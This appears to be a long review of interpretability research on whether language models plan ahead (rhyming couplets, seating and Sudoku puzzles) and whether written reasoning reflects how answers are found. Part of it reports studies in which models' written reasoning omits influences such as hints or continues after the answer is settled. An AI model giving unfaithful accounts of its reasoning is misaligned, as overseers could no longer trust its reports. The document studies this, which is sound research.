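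Changing the earlier words isn't enough by itself. "And wondered what he ought to write" begins differently from the original line, but this beginning doesn't make a word that rhymes with "night" particularly likely.

### Do the earlier words prepare the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They used ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ing" or "-ight", with 105 first lines for each. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they computed

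s = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

and added s to the activations at a single token, usually the last word of the first line. In most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as an unsteered line ended in the correct one. The clear exceptions were two models that rhymed poorly to begin with.

To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. For example, it might complete "And stood for years, enduring every", a line it had originally ended with "trick". With the first line gone, the model has no rhyme to match, so if it still picks words in "-ick" more often than chance, the rest of the line must make them more likely. All 23 models showed this effect. Lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as strongly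 as ordinary lines favoured their own.

However, the steering vector may encode meaning as well as sound, because many words ending in "-ight", such as "light", "night" and "bright", have related meanings. Steering towards them could make a model write about lamps or stars, and such a line would favour "light" even if the model had not planned a rhyme. The researchers replaced sets of training lines in which one word was too common, which reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out.

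Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets. They studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, starting with a simpler task that requires planning one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The largest model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely.

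The couplet test used 985 first lines, and the largest model found a rhyme for about 60% of them. In the circuits examined, the larger models showed little sign of planning while writing most of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that indicate an approaching line end made the models attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound they had to match.

The researchers then steered the models towards a different rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and added features for a new sound at seven times their usual strength. The larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they did plan forward. The words before the rhyme often changed too. To test whether these changes helped produce the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the steered line and the original,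 and had the steered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the changed words had not made that rhyme more likely.

A few couplets were exceptions. In these, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for a particular word slightly before writing it, such as one for "night" before it wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the model uses such features to plan a short phrase, but not a whole line.

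The choice of models can't explain why the two groups disagree, because Maar and colleagues tested Qwen models too. Their definitions are also nearly the same, but their interventions and tests differ more. Maar and colleagues transferred everything that differs on average between two sets of lines. Hanna and Ameisen changed only features for sounds, and their rule for identifying those features misses many of them, so parts of the original rhyme may have continued to influence the line.

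The tests for backward planning also differ in how small an effect they can detect. Maar and colleagues showed the model the second line alone, so even a slight preference for a rhyme could push the result above chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, which both influence the last word directly and could hide a slight preference in the words before it. The results are therefore compatible with weak backward planning in Qwen. Applying both tests to the same steered lines would show whether this is right.

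### Where models keep the rhyme

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the plan for the rhyme was in the activations at the newline. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether this holds for 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at different positions. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the newline than at the first word of the second line. In the Gemma-3 family, the largest gap in accuracy between these positions grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

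They then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. Their minimal pairs differ only in the last word of the first line, as in "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". They patched one position at a time and counted how often the second line rhymed with the other word in the pair. One patched model continued the "fright" version with "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The table gives results for patching all layers at once, with each figure based on 100 lines.

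| Model | Last word of first line patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied heavily on the rhyme information at the newline. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B also encoded the rhyme there, but replacing it had almost no effect. A probe alone would have suggested a plan at the newline in all three models.

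Patching one layer at a time showed how Gemma-3-27B moves the rhyme information. In early layers, patching the last word changed the rhyme and patching the newline did not. This reversed around layer 30 of 62, and the effect at the newline peaked at 63% in layer 33. The researchers traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 that attend from the newline to the last word. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's activations taken from the "fear" prompt, saved the output of these five heads at the newline, and inserted it into a normal run. The second line then took the other rhyme 57% of the time, which was 90% of the effect of replacing the whole newline vector at layer 33. The same procedure with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

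These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. The prompts also supply the first three words of the second line, and Ma and Rui measured only how that line ended, so they did not test backward planning.

Maar and colleagues obtained a similar picture by steering. Steering at the last word worked in every model, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, they also found two heads that carry the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second. One first line ends in "reddish brick", and after "And stood for years, enduring" the model preferred "every trick". Steered towards "-ain", it preferred "sun and rain". The logit of the first word of the new ending, minus that of the old one, rose from −2.6 to 5.48. When the researchers left the model unsteered but gave these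 two heads their outputs from the steered run, it reached 4.61. The heads therefore accounted for

(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 89%

of the effect. In three other couplets, the share was between 59% and 93%.

Gemma-3-27B uses the newline to rhyme but doesn't need it. The model still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues prevented later words from attending to the newline alone or to the last word alone, but it failed when they blocked both. The model seems to have two routes for the same information, and each can back up the other.

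### Small models and a disputed replication

In smaller models, the evidence for planning depends on which token is treated as the planning site. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) initially reported a replication of the Claude finding in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. A correction in July 2026 explained that the intervention had worked at the last token before the rhyming word, not at the newline. An intervention there can influence the next word directly, so it doesn't show that the model had a plan.

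In a follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) steered four small models at the newline itself. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples. The end of the line stayed much the same, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." Lines ended in the injected rhyme 38 times instead of 21. Excluding lines that ended in "around" itself, the counts were 23 and 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

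Jacopin also replaced the whole newline vector in Gemma 2 2B, at every layer, with one from a poem that called for a different rhyme. Of 1,260 lines, 11 ended with the other rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. The two poems' newline vectors differed, but the difference had little or no effect on the model's choice of rhyme.

Jacopin suggests that planning may require a larger model and that the small models may improvise, but doesn't treat the result as refuting the Claude finding. The result is weak evidence for improvisation because the replacement didn't change the last word of the previous line, where most open models hold information about the rhyme. Size alone doesn't explain which models use the newline, since Gemma2 9B uses it and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't.

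### Remembering the requirement or choosing the word

Interventions on the last word of the first line have another weakness as tests of planning. The word "fright" sets the rhyme, so replacing its activations is close to changing the prompt. A model that did not process rhyme until the end of the second line, and then attended back to "fright", would respond to the patch just as a planning model would. The circuit Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen works much like this. It still meets their definition of forward planning because the early representation causes the later rhyme.

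A similar distinction applies to the seating puzzle with Anna, Ben and Carla. A model may store the clue "Anna is not in seat 1" until it is needed, or it may already have worked out that Anna sits in seat 3. Features for the sound "-ight" are like the stored clue, while the "rabbit" and "habit" features in Claude are closer to a worked-out seat. Most of the interventions on open models changed a rhyme sound rather than a particular word. They show that the models keep the required sound available for later, but not that the models have already begun to choose among the words that have it.

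This difference partly explains the apparent conflict over how common planning is. Even models with a billion parameters plan if remembering the rhyme counts as planning. A stricter definition requires the model to choose a word before the line begins and build the line around it. The best evidence for that comes from Claude, and even there researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems.

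### From one condition to several

Rhyme is unusually convenient to study. It applies to one word in a known place, and researchers can change the required rhyme by changing one word of the prompt, then check the result with a pronouncing dictionary. Meaning and grammar also restrict the last word, but none of these experiments varied them systematically alongside the rhyme.

A puzzle with interacting conditions would need a stricter test. Suppose a model has to name the people in seats 1 to 3 without writing anything first. The right first name depends on who can take the other two seats. If researchers steer the model towards a different person in seat 3, it may also have to change the first two names to satisfy every clue that can still be met. In the poems, a line ending in "green" counted as a success even though it broke the rhyme, whereas the corresponding puzzle answer would be wrong.

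None of these studies traces how a model coordinates several unwritten choices in this way. A first step could be a couplet whose second line must also have exactly eight syllables. Rhyme and length would then interact, because ending on "rabbit" leaves six syllables for the rest of the line, while ending on "light" leaves seven. Researchers could change the rhyme, the length or both, and check whether the model adjusts the words before the rhyme. It may not always do so, since Maar and colleagues saw lines in which a suitable rhyming word came before the line would naturally end.

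## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was found

When writing a rhyming couplet, a model has to keep any plan for the last word in its vectors, but when it solves a puzzle with written reasoning, it can put intermediate results into the text. This suggests that models solve constraint problems in the text, and that the text explains how they do it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI took a similar view of the proof the company's model found in May 2026, telling Quanta Magazine that the model reasons as a human would and that anyone can look at its chain of thought. However, OpenAI had released only a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

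Suppose a model answers the seating puzzle with "Anna can't have seat 1. Carla can't either, because Ben has to be on her left. So Ben has seat 1, Carla has seat 2 and Anna has seat 3." Every step is correct, but three questions about how the model found the answer remain open.

- **Cause.** The model may have found the order in its layers before it wrote anything, since there are only six orders to check.
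- **Completeness.** It may have relied on something it didn't mention, such as a memory of the same puzzle.
- **Choice of steps.** The clues also rule out seat 3 for Ben. That step is just as correct but doesn't help here, and the text doesn't explain how the model came to skip it.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes cause and completeness in terms of two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call written reasoning faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate, even if it doesn't describe every internal computation.

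### Editing a model's checks in the Tower of Hanoi

*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, a 2026 study of the Tower of Hanoi, provides direct evidence that the content of the text matters. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, taking only the top disk of a stack and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves (*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, 2026), so three disks need 7 moves and eight need 255.

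The researchers gave an adapted version of the puzzle to gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models from OpenAI. Both solved about 95% of the problems when set to reason at length. The researchers found six main patterns in the models' text, including analogies, systematic search and a humanlike strategic approach. In the strategic passages, the models' checks of their own work seemed to guide the outcome. To test this, the researchers corrected some wrong checks and introduced errors into some right ones, and found that these edits affected the accuracy of the final solutions. The study's abstract does not give the size of the effect.

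The researchers also looked for the source of the checks inside the models. In both models, each layer contains many parallel MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Using causal mediation analysis, the researchers identified a small set of experts with a strong effect on checking, and they could induce checking by combining these experts' outputs. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) similarly traced checking to a few attention heads in a model trained on CountDown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Neither study examines how a model comes up with the steps it checks.

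The Tower of Hanoi, a planning puzzle, can be written as a constraint problem in which each move is a variable. A move has six possible values, because there are three pegs to take a disk from and two to put it on. The shortest solution for three disks takes seven moves, and there are 6⁷ = 279,936 possible sequences of that length. Whether a move is legal depends on all the earlier ones. The ability to check a proposed step against the rules should carry over to other constraint problems, but the ability to choose the step may not. A short recursive rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi without guessing, while a Sudoku solver has to decide where on the grid to work next.

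Success on one puzzle doesn't always carry over to another. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Bubeck attributes that paper's negative results to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

When models check their own reasoning on zebra puzzles, they often miss mistakes. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the written reasoning of Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic and two other tasks. A second model classified each step, for example as a deduction, an assumption or a check. A program then rebuilt the state of the solution and tested whether each deduction was compatible with it. On every task, Qwen3-8B's own checks caught fewer than a third of the incompatible deductions. Most wrong answers depended on an incompatible deduction, while few correct ones did.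 This would be expected if the answer depends on the text, but a hard puzzle could also cause both the bad deduction and the wrong answer. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment that changes the text but not the puzzle.

### Planting a wrong step in an ordering puzzle

Jia and Mu (2026) ran such an experiment in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. Some of the problems involve ordering three, five or seven objects, much like the seating puzzle. In one example, the changed step puts object A to the right of C instead of to the left, and the model then gives the wrong order. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B.

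| Objects to order | Followed the wrong step to a wrong answer | Corrected it | Ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.1% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| 5 | 46.5% | 27.1% | 26.4% |
| 7 | 60.0% | 18.8% | 21.2% |

The model depended more on its written reasoning as the puzzles grew, which fits the limits on how much a model can work out before it writes anything. The same pattern appears in arithmetic. When Jia and Mu altered a number in the written reasoning, Gemma followed the mistake in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems and in 64.5% on a harder set of multi-step sums.

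The percentages for the ordering puzzles are probably too high. Two people checked 35 cases that the automatic scoring had counted as followed mistakes, taken from the wider collection these puzzles belong to, and found that the model had ignored the altered step in 40% of them. The scoring tended to fail when the answer was a word or an option letter, and the ordering puzzles use option letters. The distinction between correcting a mistake and ignoring it is even less reliable. Among the cases without a wrong answer, the share labelled as ignored ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the labelling model.

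Models trained to reason at length may follow the wrong step less often. A small model distilled from DeepSeek R1 did so in 16.8% of cases on the same collection, compared with 40.9% for Gemma.

### Models that notice the edit

A model can ignore an altered step even when it needed that step, as Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) show in *Schrödinger’s CoT*. They had gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two Tower of Hanoi models, add three-digit numbers in writing. To add 111 and 435, for example, it first writes that 111 + 400 = 511 and then adds 30. The researchers changed the 511 to 611 at the start of the second sum and checked whether the model continued with 641 or 541. Averaged over all the steps tested, the model's next result followed the change 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum into its answer, it copied an altered sum only about half the time and otherwise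 gave the original.

The model therefore often had another source for the number, but it may have used it only because it detected the error. When the researchers let the model continue freely, it openly corrected the error in 73.3% of the 60 cases they labelled by hand, and followed it to a wrong answer in 3.3%. They also made the same change inside the model, one layer at a time. The model mostly followed the change in layers 5 to 19, and mostly gave the original result when the change was in earlier or later layers. Kang and colleagues suggest that early layers detect the inconsistency and the model then bypasses it, so a change introduced after this point can still affect the result. If so, experiments that edit the written reasoning underestimate how much a model relies on that reasoning when nobody edits it.

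This also helps explain a result that seems to contradict the Tower of Hanoi study. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) placed a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and measured how often the model responded faithfully. On logic problems, 12 open models averaged 58.3%, but gpt-oss-20b scored only 13.6% and gpt-oss-120b 8.6%. These two models often dropped the planted argument without pointing out its flaw, which counts as unfaithful. Under the scoring formula, a model also fails if it points out the flaw and then returns to its original view, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed. The low scores therefore show that the gpt-oss models resist arguments they didn't write, but they aren't evidence that the models ignore their own reasoning.

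A more radical objection is that the text may help regardless of its content. Valmeekam (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch on problems with a solver's steps and the solution. Models trained on steps unrelated to the problem performed about as well as those trained on correct steps. Subbarao Kambhampati, whose laboratory did this work, compares written reasoning to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where the exact words barely matter. That may be true of some models and tasks, but it doesn't fit the Tower of Hanoi results, where accuracy changed when researchers changed whether a check was right.

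### What the text leaves out

Researchers usually test whether written reasoning is complete by adding a hint to the prompt. If the hint changes the answer, a complete account would mention it. Barez and colleagues describe one such experiment, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In the seating puzzle, the hint might be "I think Ben is in seat 1". A model could accept this and work backwards to reasons why nobody else can sit there. Its text might then be identical to that of a model that started from the clues.

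In *Lie to Me* (2026), gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in none of its final answers. People who can't see a closed model's reasoning may therefore miss an influence that the model mentioned there.

Hints are artificial, and Barez and colleagues mention the objection that tests that use them can overstate the problem. Omissions occur without hints too. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) gave a Llama model pairs of puzzles with the same logical structure, one with a solution that matched a social stereotype and one with a solution that contradicted it. In one pair, the model reasoned correctly to the end when the solution matched the stereotype, but went wrong in the other version after a similar start. The clues can't explain the difference, because they work the same way in both versions. A single pair could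 differ by chance, but the example shows how a text made up entirely of deductions could leave out a factor that changed the answer.

Some of the written reasoning may also come too late to affect the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine open models settled on an answer internally with when the answer appeared in the text. The two points often differed, and the most common mismatch was that the models kept writing out reasoning after they had settled. According to Quanta Magazine, another study found that 30–60% of the steps in open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Many such steps may be harmless repetition. In the reasoning that Li and colleagues analysed, rechecking a result changed the verdict less than 5% of the time. A redundant check can still accurately describe what the model computed, even if it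 doesn't affect the answer.

### How the model chose each step

Even if the written reasoning causes the answer and leaves out nothing important, it may not show how the model produced each step. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it combines a rough estimate, similar to "something near 36 plus something near 60", with a more exact calculation. When asked how it got the result, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. Lindsey and colleagues found this mismatch, which the explanation alone could not reveal, by tracing the computation with attribution graphs.

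A written solution to a constraint problem consists of many small results, and the text does not record what happened in the model's layers while it produced them. Asking the model afterwards is unlikely to help much. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes models that were trained to make moves in games such as chess without writing anything first, and then had trouble explaining those moves.

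A language model can solve a Sudoku puzzle but fail to justify its solution. In *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language*, Maiya, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o1-preview to solve and explain 20 puzzles on 6 × 6 grids. It solved 65% of them, but when two experts rated each explanation, they agreed that it justified the solution in only 5% of their ratings. The model named correct digits but rarely gave a reason for placing them. However, the experts judged explanations written for the user, and the model's hidden reasoning may have justified the placements better.

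In the seating puzzle, at least three processes could lead a model to write "Carla can't have seat 1". It may already have worked out that Ben sits there and be writing a justification. It may have compared all the possible eliminations in parallel and picked a useful one. Or it may have learned from published solutions to begin with the lowest seat. A mirrored puzzle, in which Ben sits immediately to the right of Carla and Anna is not in seat 3, would help to test the third possibility. The useful eliminations would then concern seat 3, which only Ben can take. A model that had learned to begin with the lowest seat would first write that Ben can't have seat 1, which is true but doesn't help. This test wouldn't separate the other two processes, because both would lead the model straight to seat 3. Researchers could separate those only by examining the model's internal computation before it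 writes the first step.

The text does make some of a model's choices predictable. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the state of the written solution when Qwen3-8B was about to make a particular kind of mistake. In the 24 Game, where the player combines numbers to make 24, it predicted when the model would abandon a promising approach. Given one step where this happened and a comparable one where it didn't, the classifier rated the first as more likely to be the mistake 91% of the time. A useful signal was whether the model had already checked its current result. The predictions were generally weaker on zebra puzzles.

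Written reasoning therefore explains a substantial part of how models solve large puzzles, but much less of how they solve small ones. When a puzzle is too large to solve in the layers alone, the model probably stores many of its intermediate results in the text, and a reader can see which guesses it tried and where it made a mistake. Researchers then only have to explain how the model gets from one written step to the next, rather than how it finds a whole solution at once. The circuit for naked singles explains one kind of step in a small Sudoku model. The Tower of Hanoi study has begun to explain how general-purpose models carry out checks, but not how they choose moves.

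## What missing explanations cost when trying to improve models

A developer who reads a model's written reasoning can often find the step where a Sudoku solution went wrong, such as a 4 placed in a column that already had one. Knowing how to fix the model is harder, because the same wrong step can have several causes. The vectors at that position may not have contained the column's digits, or an attention head may have copied them from the wrong place. The training solutions may have listed the cells in an order that made the right step hard to learn. Or the model may have too few layers to compare all the cells before it writes the next digit.

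A model can fail at a constraint problem because it has too few layers or because its training text presents the steps in a bad order, and each cause calls for a different change. The score looks the same in either case, so developers who don't know which steps a model computes, and where, can't tell which component, data or design limits a skill. They have to try broad changes, such as more data, a larger model or a new prompt, and test the result. That search can be long, because testing every combination of ten possible changes takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 training runs, compared with ten runs for testing each change alone.

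### Improvement without explanations

Still, broad changes have worked extremely well without these explanations. Sudoku-Extreme scores rose sharply between April and October 2026 with no published mechanism to guide the work, though different test settings may account for part of the rise. Reinforcement learning doesn't require knowing the mechanism either, since a program that checks answers can reward whatever computation produced the right ones. With an external solver, the model only has to translate the puzzle, and the solver does the computation in steps that programmers fully know. Feedback from a solver alone also helped GPT-5.5 with Sudoku images.

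Models have improved despite missing explanations, but the lack of explanations makes it harder to repair one skill without damaging others and to predict what a change will do, including on untested inputs. For most puzzles, developers can instead test each change on thousands of new instances. This works less well for everyday questions, because nobody can list all the cases that a change might damage.

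### Prompts that fixed one case and broke its pair

The car-wash question is one of these everyday cases. The car has to be at the car wash, so the right answer is to drive unless it is already there. Li, Krishnan and Padman probed two models for this hidden requirement. They also tried to fix the mistakes by prompting ten models to reason step by step, list the preconditions, break the goal into parts, or imagine that the most prominent resource was missing. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

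| Strategy | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | +1.2 | −46.3 |
| List preconditions | +4.3 | −38.0 |
| Break the goal into parts | +3.4 | −42.4 |
| Imagine the resource missing | +2.0 | −41.6 |

The last column is calculated from the reported gap between the two accuracies. With step-by-step reasoning, for example, the gap widened by 47.5 points while accuracy on the original prompts rose by 1.2, so accuracy on the other prompts must have fallen by 46.3. The gap widened by at least 28 points in all 40 combinations of model and strategy.

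The strategies all seem to have worked by making the models mention the requirement more often, in 84–96% of answers rather than about 30–50%. Mentioning it helps when the car is at home but hurts when the car is already at the car wash, and the prompts didn't help the models recognise when the requirement mattered.

Longer reasoning did no better. The researchers gave four models between 256 and 16,384 tokens to reason with, and the size of this allowance changed the gap by at most 5 points. Even the smallest allowance widened the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 from 28 to 85 points.

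That last figure is suspiciously large. Accuracy on the original prompts stayed within 5 points of its earlier 88.6%, so Claude was right on at most about 9% of the prompts without the requirement. It would be odd for a leading model to reason about a car already at the car wash and still answer "drive" nine times out of ten. Qwen3-32B alone judged every answer, and Li, Krishnan and Padman acknowledge that it may systematically miss some kinds of failure. If it tended to count any discussion of the requirement as advice to obey it, good answers would have received the same scores.

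If the scores are roughly right, they show how developers who can't explain a model's behavior can make it worse without noticing. A developer who tested only the original prompts would have recorded a small gain and kept the new instructions. The researchers found the damage because they had already written a matching prompt for every scenario, which is rarely possible for everything a model does.

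Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that a remedy has to act inside the model, on the path from the requirement to the decision. They didn't test fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so their results don't establish this. Training on scenarios with and without the requirement might teach a model to tell them apart, even if nobody knew where in the model this happened.

### The running sum in multiplication

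Evidence from inside a model did lead to a fix for multiplication. Multiplication isn't usually presented as a constraint problem, but the columns of a long multiplication work like constraints because neighbouring columns share a carry. The columns of 47 × 36, from right to left, are as follows:

| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
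| 0 | 7×6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 7×3 + 4×6 = 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 4×3 = 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 1,692. Let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, and let rₖ be the carry out of column k. The running sum is

ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁.

The last digit of a column's running sum is the digit to write, and the remaining digits are the carry, so a model that has this sum needs nothing else from the columns to the right.

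Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. After ordinary training on 80,800 problems, it got about 81% of the individual digits right but fewer than 1% of the products. It learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the four in the middle (columns 3 to 6). A 12-layer model failed in the same way. They conclude that scale doesn't help, but they also cite a two-billion-parameter model that levelled off at 95% accuracy, so scaling up much further evidently does help.

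The same two-layer network can learn the task with a different training method, implicit chain of thought. The training text at first included the steps of the calculation. Bai and colleagues deleted eight tokens of these steps after each pass through the data, until only the problem and the answer remained. The resulting model got all 1,000 test problems right.

A linear probe recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful model than from the failed one. In the successful model, heads in the first layer each attend to a pair of digits and store information about their product at earlier positions. Heads in the second layer collect the products needed for the current column.

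This suggested a repair. The researchers went back to training without written steps but gave the model a second goal, which was to make the running sum readable from two attention heads in the second layer. Training minimised

total error = error in the predicted text + λ × error in the predicted running sum,

where λ sets the weight of the second goal. The two-layer model then reached 99%.

Bai and colleagues describe their reverse-engineering as partial, but the repair needed only one finding from it, that the failed model lacks the running sum. The running sum comes from the method taught in school, so someone could have proposed this training goal without looking inside any model. Comparing the failed model with the successful one gave the researchers a reason to choose it over other candidates and a place in the network to attach it. It is unclear how much the choice mattered, because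 they didn't try a different intermediate quantity. The repaired model also doesn't match the successful one exactly, because one of its heads attends to all the necessary digits at once, which the researchers had not seen in the other model.

The repair is also specific to multiplication, so a developer would need a new training goal for every other skill. Implicit chain of thought, the more general method, had solved the problem before Bai and colleagues explained how the resulting model worked.

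### Rival diagnoses of the same failure

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies. They argue that a digit of the answer depends on digits scattered across the prompt, and that ordinary training fails to connect them. Wei (2026) disagrees in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that the dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line. If the products of the individual binary digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells.

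Wei trained a network with 321 parameters to apply such local steps repeatedly. It learned from numbers with two to six binary digits and then solved every test problem, including those with 4,096-digit numbers. A transformer given the same grid learned each single step perfectly but failed when it had to apply the steps repeatedly.

Wei's network did not have to discover the algorithm, because the grid already contains all the products and the training data gave the correct next grid after each step. This is also why it works on numbers hundreds of times longer than those in training, since Wei knew the whole procedure beforehand and chose a network that could repeat it indefinitely. No one can make a comparable prediction about longer problems for a general-purpose model that has learned a procedure on its own.

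Wei also describes earlier work by Qiu and colleagues, who raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by carefully combining training techniques like reversing the answer's digits or starting with short problems. Researchers with different diagnoses have fixed much the same failure, so a fix that works is only weak evidence for the diagnosis behind it.

### Wrong cells in a 4 × 4 Sudoku

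If a probe can detect which cells of a Sudoku are wrong, the natural plan is to have the model redo those cells. Diffusion language models seem well suited to this. They start from a blank answer and fill in the positions in any order, with the whole answer in view, so they can also blank out a position and fill it again. In *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the plan on 190 Sudokus with 4 × 4 grids. They first trained their diffusion model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, on worked solutions.

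Given a wrong cell and a correct one picked at random, a linear probe on the model's activations rated the wrong cell as more likely to be an error 83.8% of the time. The model was less confident in its digit for the wrong cell only 68.5% of the time, so the activations contained information about errors that the confidence scores did not show.

However, redoing the cells mostly failed. For the 77 puzzles the model got wrong, the researchers used the correct solutions to blank out every wrong cell, which is better than any probe could do. The model repaired only 6 puzzles. When the researchers also blanked out part of the written reasoning before the answer, it repaired 13. Using the solutions again to choose the best amount to blank out for each puzzle raised this to 15.

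Suppose the last two cells of a row need a 3 and a 4, and the model has swapped them. If it redoes only one, the other still forces the same wrong digit. If it redoes both, the written steps that led to the wrong order are still there, and the model is likely to follow them again. When the researchers blanked out a single wrong cell, the model gave the original wrong digit an average probability of 87%.

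Oh and colleagues therefore built a verifier, called DiVR, that predicts from a partly finished answer whether the final answer will be correct, without having to locate the error. It uses the model's parameters plus a small trained addition, and learns only from whether finished answers were right. When its score is low, the model writes four new versions of the latest block of 32 tokens and keeps the most promising one.

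The verifier raised the average score of a related model, LLaDA-8B-Base, from 35.3% to 43.4% on five tests of mathematics and programming, using two to three and a half times as much computation. The researchers had already fine-tuned this model on school mathematics. The test closest to Sudoku, which was not included, was the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, where the verifier raised the score from 35.6% to 47.2%. Fine-tuning alone had raised the Countdown score from 10.6% to 35.6%, more than twice the verifier's gain, without any study of the model's activations.

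Oh and colleagues didn't need to know how the model solves a Sudoku. The probe showed that the activations contain useful information about errors, which was a reason to train a verifier on them. But the most useful experiment, in which the model repaired 6 of 77 puzzles, required only the correct solutions, not the activations. It ruled out redoing flagged cells before anyone built a system to do it.

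### Training what a model would say if interrupted

A method from Anthropic depends more directly on a claim about how models work internally. The Jacobian lens shows which words an activation makes a model more likely to say later. Gurnee and colleagues had used it to argue that models reason silently with the same representations they use for speech. If they are right, changing what a model would say about a situation should also change how it acts in that situation, even when it says nothing.

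In a method called counterfactual reflection training, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They did not train the ethical behaviour itself, but the model behaved better in the same situations when nobody interrupted it. In those situations, the lens now showed words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" in the model's internal representations. Removing these representations largely undid the improvement.

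Of the repairs described here, this is the best example of an account of a model's internals leading to a prediction that few people would otherwise have made. Removing a few word directions undoes most of the effect, which should not happen if training on text about honesty makes a model more honest by some ordinary route. The account is still far from describing the complete mechanism, since Gurnee and colleagues can't explain how a concept gets into this set of representations.

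Researchers have used the method for ethical behaviour, but it could also be tested on hidden requirements. They could train a model to say, when interrupted, whether an errand requires the car, using scenarios with and without the requirement. If the account is right, the model's uninterrupted answers should improve in both kinds of scenario. If the training merely makes the requirement more prominent, accuracy should fall on the scenarios without it, as it did with the four prompting strategies.

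### How complete an explanation researchers should aim for

Partial knowledge was enough for these repairs, and researchers disagree about whether to pursue a more complete explanation. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, began with that larger goal. In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that finding out what models are thinking and how they operate is a task of overriding importance. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) report in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and that Google DeepMind had announced a month earlier that it was giving such work a lower priority.

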